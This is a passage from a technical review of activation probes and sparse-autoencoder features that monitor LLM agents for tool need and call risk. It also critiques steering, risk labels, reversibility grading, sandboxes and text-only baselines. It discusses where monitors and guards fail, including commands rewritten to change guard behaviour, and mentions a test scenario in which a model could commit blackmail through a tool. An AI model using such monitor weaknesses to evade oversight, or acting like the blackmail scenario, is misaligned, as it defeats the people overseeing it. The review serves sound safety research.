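An auditor would learn very little from these labels about why the balance-sheet step needs a search. A conversation about company accounts contains numbers and formal language before the search, when the agent needs a tool, and after it, when the figures are already in the text. The auditor could also find the numbers by reading the conversation. The auditor needs to know whether the model's state reflects that the latest figures are missing, and the labels don't show this.

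Such features can still predict tool calls. Tool results often contain numbers and structured text, so a feature for numbers might help a probe detect that a tool has just returned its data, in which case its weight would be negative. The published list gives no weights, so readers can't tell which features raise or lower the need score. Two of the five GPT-OSS features also rank among the top five for the risk probe, which suggests they pick up something general about the text.

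Tatsat and Shater have a language model write each label from the examples that activate the feature most strongly. They then check the label against those same examples and, where possible, against descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. They describe the labels as aids to interpretation, not definitive names.

This check can catch a label that doesn't fit the strongest examples, but it doesn't show what activates the feature at ordinary strength. If the labels come from single-token examples, they also may not describe what activates the same feature when the SAE encodes an average of 32 tokens.

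Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was wrong. Another feature, for strings of numbers, partly predicted whether a headline dated from the Obama administration, with an AUROC of 0.782. Its label may have been accurate, but it did little to explain the prediction.

Another of their examples shows how an uninformative label can be useful. A feature that responds mainly to punctuation separated ChatGPT texts from human texts with an AUROC of 0.82. The label made them suspicious, and they found a flaw in the dataset: the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period, and the human texts more often ended in a space. A punctuation feature near the top of a need probe should raise the same suspicion, since it might reflect how the Nemotron records are formatted.

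Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that this flaw can be found without an SAE. They ran an ordinary raw probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. SAE features still have practical advantages, because public labels for them often already exist and they divide a prediction into several parts that a person can check separately.

Some released toolkits test their labels more strictly. *Explaining AI agent decisions with the kiji inspector™* (Hapke and Cardozo, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit from the software company Dataiku. The toolkit compares pairs of similar requests that need different tools, such as asking for a product's latest version and changing that version in a file. It trains an SAE on the model's states at the point where the model chooses a tool, looks for features that differ between the paired requests, and has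 a language model label them.

The toolkit then checks whether each label predicts the individual tokens that activate the feature. A label such as "requests to change a file" might pick out the right requests even if the feature responds only to the word "version", and this check could expose the error. In *Opening the Black Box*, QCon AI Boston's description of a talk about the toolkit, Hapke warns against treating labels as ground truth without such a check. The check can't show that an explanation identifies the cause of a decision, though the description presents it as evidence of this. A label may describe a feature perfectly even if the feature has no effect on which tool the model chooses.

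An operator may not have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. A raw probe's weight vector w lies in the same space as the SAE's feature directions d_j, the columns of W_dec, so its total can also be divided among the features:

w·h + b = Σ z_j (w·d_j) + w·b_dec + w·(h − ĥ) + b

Each feature contributes its activation times the dot product of its direction with w. The term w·(h − ĥ) is the part of the score that the SAE's features don't account for. If that term is large, a list of named features would be misleading, and the operator could tell from the term's size. Tatsat and Shater compare the two probes only as alternatives, but splitting the raw probe's score into SAE features would keep that probe's accuracy and still allow an audit.

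### Removing features from the probe

Tatsat and Shater set the top-ranked features to zero on ten held-out steps per model. They counted how often the probe's prediction changed and measured how far its probability moved on average.

| Model | Features removed | Answers changed | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
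| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.058 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

Removing random features had almost no effect. The GPT-OSS probe therefore depends heavily on a few features, while the Gemma probe spreads its weight across more features. The rates are very uncertain because there were only ten steps. Four changes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

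The zeroing affects only the probe, so the result follows directly from the probe's weights. In the invented balance-sheet example, removing the "numbers and numerical data" feature lowers the total from 1.0 to −0.1 and the probability from 73% to 48%. This changes the probe's answer but not the agent's action.

The same example shows how removing more features can have less effect, as happened when Tatsat and Shater removed 20 features instead of 10 in GPT-OSS. Removing "coordinates, measurements" as well raises the total to 0.1 and changes the answer back, because that feature's contribution was negative.

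The difference between the models may also come from the training penalties, since the lasso used for GPT-OSS concentrates weight on fewer features than the elastic net used for Gemma. So the result doesn't show that Gemma itself represents the need for a tool in a more distributed way. Gong and colleagues, by contrast, changed their transcoder features while the model was running.

### Steering against needless calls

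In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) make such a change with SAE features. They study over-calling, where a model calls a tool when it should first ask the user for a missing detail. For example, a user might ask for a song on Spotify without naming the song or the device to play it on. They use prompts from When2Call and six models with up to 9 billion parameters.

For each model, they trained an SAE at one middle-to-late layer, first on about 50 million tokens of web text and then on about 10 million tokens of When2Call training data. They ran the model on the test prompts and had another language model sort its responses. They then compared the SAE features at the last token of prompts where the model called a tool with those where it asked for information. The features that best separated the two groups became the "call" and "no-call" features.

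Five or fewer of these features usually predicted the model's action almost as well as a probe on the full hidden state. So SAE encoding doesn't have to reduce accuracy as much as it did for Tatsat and Shater. But Shi and colleagues had several advantages. They encoded a single token, used SAEs trained on similar prompts, and predicted what the model would do, which is often easier than predicting what the task needs. Their probe on the full hidden state may also have been easy to match, since for Qwen3.5-4B it had 2,560 inputs and only about 2,900 training examples.

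To measure the bias towards calling, they subtracted the average activation of the no-call features from that of the call features. They called the difference the margin, m, and fitted this formula to the model's decisions:

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

If the decision depended only on which group of features was more active, β₀ would be zero and a margin of zero would mean a 50% chance of a call. For Qwen3.5-4B, β was 4.0 and β₀ was 2.1, which gives an 89% chance at a margin of zero and a 50% chance at a margin of −0.53. All six models had a positive β₀ in the main analysis. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models have a built-in bias toward calling a tool that doesn't depend on the activity of these features.

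The fit doesn't fully support that conclusion. If the call features had a stronger effect per unit of activation, a model with no built-in preference could also call when both sets of features are equally active, at a margin of zero. The offset β₀ also partly restates the behavior it is meant to explain, because it depends on how often the model called in the fitted data. The fit for Qwen3.5-4B used 1,889 calls and 419 requests for information. If both had been equally common, the standard correction for a logistic fit would lower β₀ to about 0.6 and the chance of a call at zero margin to about 65%, leaving a much weaker preference for calling.

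The steering method doesn't depend on this interpretation. It aims to lower every margin by β₀/β, or 0.53 for Qwen3.5-4B. To do this, it subtracts the directions of the call features from the hidden state and adds those of the no-call features, at every token the model generates. Shi and colleagues averaged the results over six settings, with 5 to 30 features on each side:

| Model | Calls when it should | Asks when it should | Overall accuracy |
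|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0% → 91.8% | 37.8% → 51.1% | 69.8% → 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% → 91.7% | 37.6% → 54.6% | 69.9% → 75.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6% → 89.8% | 2.3% → 9.4% | 55.2% → 53.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2% → 99.2% | 5.6% → 5.6% | 57.1% → 57.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7% → 86.7% | 34.7% → 45.9% | 66.0% → 68.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0% → 89.9% | 41.7% → 45.8% | 69.3% → 70.1% |

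Calling a tool was correct on 1,295 of the 2,357 test prompts, so a model that always called one would score 54.9%. Both Gemma models scored barely above that before steering, and steering didn't help them. It improved the other four models by one to five points. Even after steering, these models failed to ask in about half of the cases where they should have.

Shi and colleagues separately checked how steering affected calls that the models were right to make. Across the five models other than Gemma-3-1B, steering kept 95.7% of these calls, and their names and arguments were about as accurate as before. Nearly all the lost calls came from the half with the lower margins. Gemma-3-1B lost 24% of its calls even with fewer features.

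Simpler changes can have larger effects. Adding a sentence that told Qwen3.5-4B to ask when details were missing doubled the rate at which it asked when it should, to 77.3%, but its rate of correct calls fell to 68.1%. Switching on the model's written reasoning worked better overall, raising the rate of asking from 36.3% to 59.3% and lowering the rate of correct calls by less than one point, although the model has to write more text.

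Shi and colleagues also compared their SAE method with steering by a raw vector, a difference between average hidden states like the one Esakkiraja and colleagues used. They built both steering vectors from When2Call and tested them with the Qwen and Ministral models on 100 tasks from ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. Average accuracy was 78.0% without steering, 82.75% with the raw vector and 83.75% with the SAE features. The SAE's lead over the raw vector is four responses out of 400.

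## Can a probe tell how consequential the next action will be?

A need probe doesn't distinguish a web search from an email, because both are tool calls. To tell them apart, Tatsat and Shater trained a risk probe that sorts the next call into a low, medium or high tier. It reads SAE features of the same averaged hidden states as their need probe, 1,000 features for each model. It has one weight vector per tier, and a softmax turns the three totals into probabilities:

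p_k = exp(w_k·z + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·z + b_j)

If the totals for low, medium and high are 2, 0 and 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 9% and 24%. The probe outputs the most probable tier, so it would output "low" despite a 24% chance of a high-risk call.

### Risk tiers from tool names

The labels come from keywords in the names of the tools:

| Tier | Tools | What they do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
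| Low | 920 | Search, look up or read | financial data access |
| Medium | 27 | Create or write something of limited scope | write_file, create_room, run-code |
| High | 21 | Handle logins, send messages or run dangerous commands | modifypassword, sendemail, python_exec |

The tiers describe the action rather than the topic, so looking up a company's debts is low-risk even though finance is a serious subject. The scheme is reasonable as a rough sorting, though Tatsat and Shater themselves call it heuristic.

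Its main weakness is that it ignores the call's arguments. An agent can use "write_file" to save a new note or to overwrite the only copy of a company's accounts, and both calls are labelled medium-risk. A call to "execute_command" is labelled high-risk whether it lists the files in a folder or deletes them. The names are also an unreliable guide, since "run-code" is medium-risk and "python_exec" is high-risk, though both evidently run code. A probe that judged real consequences perfectly would be scored as wrong on some of these calls.

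Because the label depends only on the tool's name, a lookup table would get every tier right once the model has written the call. The probe's only advantage is that it predicts the tier before the model generates the call. A risk probe would be much more useful if it could predict something that can't be looked up from the tool's name.

### What 90% accuracy means here

These are the GPT-OSS probe's answers on 987 held-out steps at which the recorded agent called a tool:

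| Actual tier | Probe answers low | Probe answers medium | Probe answers high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 49 |

The probe is right on 891 calls (90.3%). Always answering "low" would be right on the 876 low-risk calls (88.8%), only 15 fewer.

Unlike the constant answer, the probe catches most high-risk calls. It flags 69 calls as high-risk, and 49 of those flags are correct. There are also 69 calls that really are high-risk, so recall and precision are both 71%. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 80%. Of the 20 high-risk calls it misses, the probe puts 17 in the low tier, so a gate that lets low-risk calls through would run those 17 without review.

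The probe is weakest on the medium tier. It correctly labels 24 of the 42 medium-risk calls, but it labels 67 calls as medium-risk in total, and 40 of those are low-risk.

The F1 scores for the three tiers are 0.95, 0.44 and 0.71, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.70. Tatsat and Shater report this figure in their appendix but 0.64 in their main table. For Gemma, they report 0.67 in the appendix and 0.62 in the main table. The confusion matrices support the appendix figures in both cases.

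The next table compares the two SAE probes with a raw probe on GPT-OSS. The "always low" rows and the recall and precision figures are calculated from the published matrices.

| | GPT-OSS, SAE probe | Gemma, SAE probe | GPT-OSS, raw probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls tested | 987 | 1,004 | 964 |
| Accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% | 94.0% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| Recall, high-risk calls | 71% | 69% | 77% |
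| Precision, high-risk calls | 71% | 67% | 89% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 of always answering "low" | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Gemma's SAE probe has much the same strengths and weaknesses as the one for GPT-OSS. The raw probe on GPT-OSS is clearly better, beating its constant baseline by 76 calls and giving only 8 false high-risk alerts, compared with 20 for the SAE probe. A raw probe on Gemma did better still, with an accuracy of 96.3% and a macro-F1 of 0.855, but there is no published confusion matrix to show its errors.

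The two GPT-OSS probes were tested on different sets of calls. The raw probe's set has 23 fewer calls but 14 more high-risk ones, so it can't be a subset of the SAE probe's set. This makes the size of the gap uncertain, though the different test calls are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Steps without a call

A live monitor must also handle steps where the agent isn't about to call a tool. The risk probe's labels exist only for tool calls, so it is unclear what its score means at other steps.

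The company finance session from the discussion of need probes shows the problem. At the first step of each new request, the risk probe gives low risk a probability of at least 0.936, which makes sense for lookups. At the follow-up step after the Tesla request, that probability drops to 0.438 and the prediction changes to medium risk. The need score at that step is low, so the agent was probably about to report Tesla's figures rather than call a tool. Tatsat and Shater take the change as evidence that the risk probe doesn't merely duplicate the need probe. But the risk score may equally be meaningless there, because the probe wasn't trained on steps of that kind.

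An operator could ignore the risk score unless the need probe predicts a call, but this would miss every high-risk call that either probe misses. The GPT-OSS need probe finds 74% of the steps that need a tool, and the risk probe finds 71% of high-risk calls. If both rates held when the probes were combined and their errors were independent, the combination would catch about 53% of high-risk calls.

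### When high-risk calls are rare

High-risk calls make up 7% of the GPT-OSS test set, but many real agents make them less often, and the rarer they are, the more of the alerts are false. If π is the share of calls that are high-risk, R the recall and F the share of other calls that set off a false alert, then

share of alerts that are right = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For the GPT-OSS SAE probe, R is 71% and F is 20 out of 918, or 2.2%. Suppose an agent mostly looks up orders, and only one call in 200 changes a password or sends an email, so π is 0.5%. In 10,000 calls there are 50 high-risk ones, and the probe catches about 36 of them. The other 9,950 calls set off about 217 false alerts, so only about 36 of 253 alerts, or 14%, are right.

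| High-risk share of calls | Alerts that are right, SAE probe | Alerts that are right, raw probe |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 71% | 86% |
| 2% | 40% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 30% |

Whether 14% is good enough depends on what an alert does. If a reviewer needs a minute for each, the 253 alerts take about four hours and catch 36 of the 50 high-risk calls, which may well be worth the time. If each alert blocks the agent, 217 needless interruptions are a serious drawback. An operator could also require a higher probability before raising an alert, but Tatsat and Shater report results only for the most probable tier, so it is unknown how many more high-risk calls the probe would then miss.

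The false-alert rate could change too. Judging from the features the risk probe relies on, an agent at a password help desk might set off far more false alerts than one that looks up orders.

### Passwords and logins

The five top-ranked risk features for Gemma all concern accounts:

- "usernames, passwords, authentication"
- "password creation, security management"
- "logging in, accounts, authentication"
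- "password formats and examples"
- "password / account security"

For GPT-OSS, the top feature is "password generation / programming". The others, which include "notable figures, formal declarations" and "motivation / overcoming challenges", are harder to connect with risk.

Tatsat and Shater suggest that the probe detects signs of consequence in the surrounding context instead of relying on tool names alone. The Gemma labels make more sense than the need probe's labels about numbers and punctuation. But the high tier includes tools for registering users, fetching login tokens, changing and recovering passwords, and deleting accounts, so training on these tiers teaches the probe to associate talk of passwords with high risk. A request to look up advice on strong passwords would probably activate the same features, though the search is harmless.

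None of the ten labels refers to sending a message, deleting something or taking an irreversible step, but the high tier also contains tools for email, instant messages and shell commands. The probe may detect these through lower-ranked features, or it may mostly miss them. If 40 of the 69 high-risk calls in the GPT-OSS test concerned accounts and the probe caught them all, its overall recall of 71% would mean it caught only 9 of the other 29, or 31%. Counts of hits and misses for each tool would show which is true, but the published results don't include them.

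### High-stakes conversations

Larger tests exist for a related kind of probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a language model's output or actions could have serious real-world consequences.

The labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, which rated each text from 1 (extremely low stakes) to 10 (extremely high stakes). The researchers kept texts rated 1 to 3 as low-stakes and 8 to 10 as high-stakes, and dropped the rest. To check the ratings, they graded a sample of the test texts by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o's high-or-low label 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time.

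GPT-4o also wrote the roughly 8,000 training texts. It first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, then wrote a message for each situation. In one pair, a teacher finds that a chemical plant is poisoning the sea, and another teacher's class loses interest in a compost heap. The messages vary in language, length and tone so that a probe can't rely on cues such as an anxious tone.

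The best probes read every token of the conversation in Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80. One of them, the attention probe, learns two vectors. The first, θ_v, scores each token's hidden state a_t, and the second, θ_q, decides how much that score counts:

total = Σ α_t (θ_v·a_t), with α_t = exp(θ_q·a_t) / Σ_s exp(θ_q·a_s)

In one example, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the weights were higher on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the request as low-stakes. A probe on the last token alone did consistently worse. Tatsat and Shater's risk probe reads only the last 32 tokens, so it may have a similar problem if the user mentioned much earlier that a file has no backup.

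The test used six existing datasets, including medical notes, social media posts about mental health and ToolACE, a set of tool-use conversations. The attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 across them. For Llama-3.3-70B itself, when asked to judge the stakes, the paper reports 0.929 in one passage and 0.970 in another. With cut-offs that flagged 1% of the low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

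Half of the test texts were high-stakes, so the base-rate problem applies here too. If only one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the same cut-off would give 43 correct alerts and 99 false ones in 10,000 conversations. The test also left out texts with middling ratings, which made it easier than real traffic.

The probe needs far less computation, however. For an 800-token conversation, about the average in ToolACE, it takes some 13 million arithmetic operations, assuming the monitored model has already computed the hidden states. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B takes about 110 trillion, more than eight million times as many. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter. When they sent only the 40% of texts with the least certain probe scores to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and averaged the two scores for those texts, the combination did as well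 as using that model on every text.

Word choice explains only part of the probe's success. A classifier that only counts words was right on 88.9% of the training texts, but a similar one did much worse than the probe on the six test sets. The probe still made mistakes because of single words. For example, it flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not when the researchers removed "emergency".

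### Serious conversations and serious actions

The stakes of a conversation don't reliably indicate how consequential the agent's next action will be. A user deciding whether to sell their house may need ten searches, none of which changes anything. Another user may casually ask an agent to tidy up a folder, and the agent may delete the only copy of a thesis. A probe that detects high-stakes conversations would tend to flag every step of the conversation about the house, so its alerts wouldn't help an operator choose which call to stop.

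The two kinds of label conflict on some ToolACE examples. Reporting a stock price can count as high-stakes if the agent serves a trading company, but the keyword scheme labels the same lookup low-risk. Both labels are defensible, because a wrong price could cost a trader money but the lookup itself changes nothing. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe often missed high-stakes tasks that look routine, like this one.

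Neither label takes account of how likely a mistake is. *CASEL* (2026) separates the probability p that a call is wrong from the consequence c if it is, and multiplies them:

expected loss = p × c

Say a lookup has a 20% chance of being wrong and a consequence of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an email has a 2% chance and a consequence of 0.6. The expected losses are 0.002 and 0.012, so the email deserves more attention even though the agent is much less likely to get it wrong. A risk probe at best estimates the consequence, not the chance of error, so it should flag every password change, including the ones users asked for.

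Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, combines uncertainty and risk without reading hidden states. A small model proposes each call, and a gate passes uncertain calls to a larger model, applying a stricter standard to calls labelled as changing or destroying something. On 52 test tasks, the small model alone made 8 calls that were both wrong and risky. With the gate there were 2, the same as when the larger model handled everything. These counts are too small to show how much the risk labels contributed.

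### Can anyone undo the action?

Several 2026 works grade an action's consequence by whether it can be reversed. This doesn't by itself account for the arguments in a tool call. For example, *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) has five levels that take reversibility into account, but its annotators assign them from a tool's name and description.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, also examine the arguments. Their scale runs from R0, for reading, to R4, which covers sending content to outsiders and any call that their software doesn't recognise. A change counts as R1 only if it meets three conditions:

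- The system has a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent or user can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

Overwriting the company accounts could be R1 if a saved copy exists, and a higher class if not. So the class depends on both the call and the deployment, and neither appears in the tool's name.

Such grades are hard to get right. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. The resulting grades matched their own draft grades for only 75 tools and were higher for most of the others. In their experiments, the documented way to undo a Git commit (a saved set of changes to code) failed to restore everything when a merge was pending. Restoring a file from a saved copy could also erase a colleague's later edits.

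Reversibility isn't the same as consequence either. Sending a thank-you email is irreversible but harmless, while a mistaken payment may be refunded too late to cover the rent. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility as a supplement to judgments of severity.

Blocking actions that can't be undone can also make an agent worse at its tasks. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed action, given the current state of the database. Handwritten rules score each reversing step from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the lowest of these scores. If one step scores 0.95 and another, which incurs a cancellation fee, scores 0.7, the sequence scores 0.7. The system refuses the call because this is below the threshold of 0.8. In simulated customer service, this method raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain.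 It helped four weaker models with airline bookings but often hurt stronger models and retail tasks. The task score doesn't directly measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

### What the call actually changes

The most direct way to grade how consequential a call is is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and see what changes. *Lumen-bench* (2026) does this with stored tool calls because a call can look harmful but have no effect. For example, a call that filters job candidates by a discriminatory criterion does nothing if the records have no field for it. *SafeClawBench* (2026) likewise counts attempted calls separately from changes in the sandbox and from harmful outcomes.

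This kind of label doesn't depend on how the model writes the call, whereas the output of automated guards often does. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote agents' actions as shell commands with the same effect in *ToolRosetta*, the false-positive rates of four out of five specialised guards rose by 21 to 47 percentage points on one benchmark.

A sandbox can also check calls in a running agent. One method tested in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tries each proposed action on a copy of the current state and runs it for real only if the outcome passes the safety checks. This requires an accurate copy, which is feasible for a folder of files but difficult for a stock market or the recipient of an email.

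Sandbox results could provide better labels for a risk probe. Researchers could store the hidden state at the decision point, let the model write its call, run the call in a sandbox and label the stored state by what the call changed. They could then test whether the probe distinguishes between calls to the same tool, for example by scoring a "write_file" call that destroys data above one that saves a new note. Tatsat and Shater's keyword labels don't allow this test because every "write_file" call has the same label.

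## Does a probe read the coming action or only the situation?

A risk probe should estimate the consequence of the agent's next call. But some conversations lead to consequential calls more often than others, so a probe can score well just by recognizing the topic, the format of the prompt or the stage of the conversation. Tatsat and Shater give an example in which this may have happened. They took the GPT-OSS risk probe, which they had trained on Nemotron sessions, and applied it to a trading session from BFCL:

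| Expected call | Assigned tier | Probe's probability of high risk |
|---|---|---|
| place_order | high | 0.984 |
| get_order_details | low | 0.668 |
| cancel_order | medium | 0.812 |
| get_account_info | low | 0.837 |
| create_ticket | medium | 0.983 |

The probe rated all five steps high-risk, although two of the calls were only lookups. A gate that blocked calls rated high-risk would have stopped both lookups. The probe's rating matched the assigned tier at one step, while rating every step low-risk would have matched at two.

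The probe may have responded to the subject of trading, or to BFCL's prompt format, which differs from Nemotron's. It may also have responded to the risk of the coming call, since the riskier call has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs of steps with different tiers. But a random ordering of the five scores would do at least that well one time in ten, and in one of the seven pairs the scores differ by only 0.001.

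A probe that reads the coming action should rank calls correctly even when the situation stays the same. Within the trading session, for example, it should score an order clearly above a lookup. A probe that reads only the situation would give every step in that session about the same score.

The training labels limit what a probe can learn about the model's next action. A call probe is trained on what the model itself did. Tatsat and Shater's risk probe uses hidden states from GPT-OSS, but its labels come from the recorded agent's calls. If GPT-OSS was about to search and the recorded agent sent an email, the label is still "high". The probe therefore learns what an agent typically does at such a point, which is a property of the situation.

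### Three readings that failed as early warnings

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tested three ways of predicting harmful behavior from a model's internal state, each on a different model. None produced a robust monitor.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one direction separates a fine-tuned version of the model from the base version with an AUROC of 1.000. The reading along this direction stayed below its alarm threshold in all 143 contexts checked just before the assistant's turn, and in all 342 cases where the model was given the opening of an unsafe response and continued it.

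The 342 cases are the more informative result, because a working monitor should have raised an alarm on them. If the cases were independent, the true detection rate is very likely below 1%. A lower threshold might have caught some of them, since the figures include only threshold crossings. The direction may have failed because it detects only that the model has been fine-tuned, which is just as true when the response is harmless.

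For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the hidden state at the last token of unsafe response openings identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points higher than always giving the most common answer.

A probe can get a similar AUROC from the domain alone. Suppose the model continues 95% of the unsafe openings in one domain, 80% in another and 50% in a third, with equally many openings in each. A probe that outputs these three rates would have an AUROC of 0.77. Its accuracy would be 75%, the same as always predicting that the model continues. It also couldn't distinguish between openings from the same domain.

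The transfer results suggest that the Llama probes had a similar weakness. When Fomin and colleagues trained the probes on one domain and tested them on another, the probes showed no gain in five of the six combinations. They may have detected real signs of the coming behavior that differ from domain to domain, but they would still be of little use in a domain nobody had anticipated.

The third test used directions for emotion concepts in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail through a tool. The readings made sense as descriptions of emotion, but when two runs began with the same text, their internal states were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed. Steering with the emotion directions also looked less specific when compared with steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

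### Identical text gives identical states

The result for the two Gemma runs follows from how these models work. The hidden state at token t is a fixed function of the tokens up to that point:

h_t = F(x₁, …, x_t)

If two runs share their first t tokens, they have the same h_t, and every probe gives them the same score. Rounding can cause tiny differences between runs, but these contain no information about later input. A need probe, a sparse autoencoder or any other reader would therefore fail in the same way as emotion vectors. If the next message gives one agent a reason for blackmail and the other a lunch invitation, no earlier reading can show which agent will receive which message.

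Two runs can also diverge without any difference in the input, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the model calls a tool in a share q of the runs from one context. If a probe outputs p for that context, its average loss over these runs is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

The slope of this loss with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = q. Training therefore pushes the probe's output towards q, the probability of a call in that context. It can't teach the probe to predict the outcome of a particular run.

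This limits the score of even a perfect probe. If the model calls a tool 90% of the time in half of the contexts and 10% of the time in the rest, a probe that outputs exactly these probabilities has an AUROC of 0.90. No other method that reads the same states could score higher. The 0.801 for the Llama probes may partly reflect this limit if the model sampled its continuations.

Researchers can estimate q by running the same prompt repeatedly. With 20 runs and a true q of 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10. Comparing a probe's output with these estimates would show whether errors come from the probe or from the model's randomness.

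Cheng and colleagues removed this randomness by always having the model choose its most likely next token. They computed the model's tendency to call a tool as

P(call) = p(tool token) / (p(tool token) + p(best other token))

where the tool token is the one that opens a call. The model makes a call exactly when this value exceeds 0.5. At the last token of the prompt, the model's own output therefore settles the question, and a call probe can at best match it. A call probe is useful only where this output isn't available yet, such as at an earlier layer or before a long stretch of written reasoning.

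### What a classifier can learn from the text

The hidden state is a function of the text, so another program could in principle make the same prediction from the text alone. To support a claim that a probe reads something internal, researchers should first compare the probe with a text-only classifier trained on the same prompts and labels.

*Structured but Silent* includes this comparison. Its probes sort requests by three yes-or-no properties, which together give eight classes: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change to some system. The researchers trained on 1,600 requests and tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One text-only classifier counts words and word pairs, a second also counts short strings of letters, and a third uses sentence vectors from E5, a separate language model.

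| Method | All three properties right, ordinary requests | All three properties right, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Text-only classifiers | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |
| The models' own answers | 54–69% | not reported |

The eight classes are equally common among the 920 ordinary requests, so always guessing the same class would be right 12.5% of the time. The text-only classifiers' scores are closer to the probes' scores than to 12.5%.

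The 220 misleading requests contain words that suggest a wrong label. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the agent needs live data, but the answer is already in the request. On these requests, the probes score 20 to 24 points higher than the best text-only classifier, so they detect more than word choice. They are still far less accurate here than on ordinary requests.

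The last row of the table is also relevant to the claim that hidden states are a better guide than a model's own statements. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were right on 94% of the ordinary requests and the model's own answers on 68%. But the classifier that counts words and letter strings reached 86% without access to the model, 18 points above the model's own answers. Much of the 26-point gap between the probes and those answers may therefore come from having 1,600 labeled examples, while the model saw only four in its prompt. The same caveat applies to Sun and colleagues' comparison of their need probe with untrained confidence scores.

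The remaining advantage may arise only because Llama-3.1-8B represents the meaning of a request better than E5 does, so it doesn't show that the probes detect what the model is about to do. As with need probes, a test across models would help. If a probe on another model's hidden states predicted the first model's calls equally well, there would be no reason to think that the original probe reads anything specific to the model it monitors.

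The labels in *Structured but Silent* also describe the request rather than an action, so the probes are designed to read the situation. "Find a hotel" counts as read-only even if the user means to book one, and no model called a tool in the experiment.

Tatsat and Shater report no text-only baseline for either of their probes, and even a simple one might do well. In trajectory 3344, a rule that only checks whether the user has just made a request agreed with the need probe at 14 of 16 steps. For the risk probe, a baseline could use the tools available in the session. Of the 968 tools in their scheme, 920 are low-risk, so many sessions may offer only low-risk tools. A probe that recognized those sessions would be right about every call in them without predicting which tool the agent would call. Testing the probe only on sessions that offer both lookups and riskier tools would remove this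 shortcut.

Similar checks matter for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends controlling for answers that the oracle could get by reconstructing the text from the activation, and also testing the oracle with no activation. In a case study on topics censored in Chinese models, the oracle's answers depended mainly on what it had learned in its own pretraining.

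### The same situation with a different action

Researchers can hold the situation fixed by comparing prompts that are nearly the same but lead to different actions. In the trading session, they could change only the last message, so that it asks the agent either to cancel an order or to show its details. If the risk probe gave both versions the same high score, it would be responding to the trading session in general.

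*Structured but Silent* applies this idea to requests. A large part of its data comes from 210 scenarios, each with one request from each of eight classes. A probe that detected only the scenario would be right one time in eight on these requests. The high scores therefore can't come from the scenario alone, although the requests within a scenario still differ in wording.

A probe can succeed from that difference in wording alone. In the verb pairs of Gong and colleagues, the one word that changes indicates the answer, so a probe could succeed as early as layer 1.

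Their data also suggest a better test, which would use an equal mix of two tools. "Write" led to far more calls with the file-writing tool, and "review" led to far more with the tool for submitting reviews. In an equal mix, "write" would lead to a call 67% of the time and "review" 52%, so the verb alone would be a poor predictor. To predict calls well, a probe would have to detect whether the verb fits the tool.

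*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) compares harmful requests with matched benign requests that look similar on the surface, in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Schwarz describes the probes as "risk detectors, not context adjudicators". In an agent, such a probe might respond to any mention of deleting files, whether the user wants to clear a temporary folder or destroy a colleague's work.

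### New scenarios and unrelated directions

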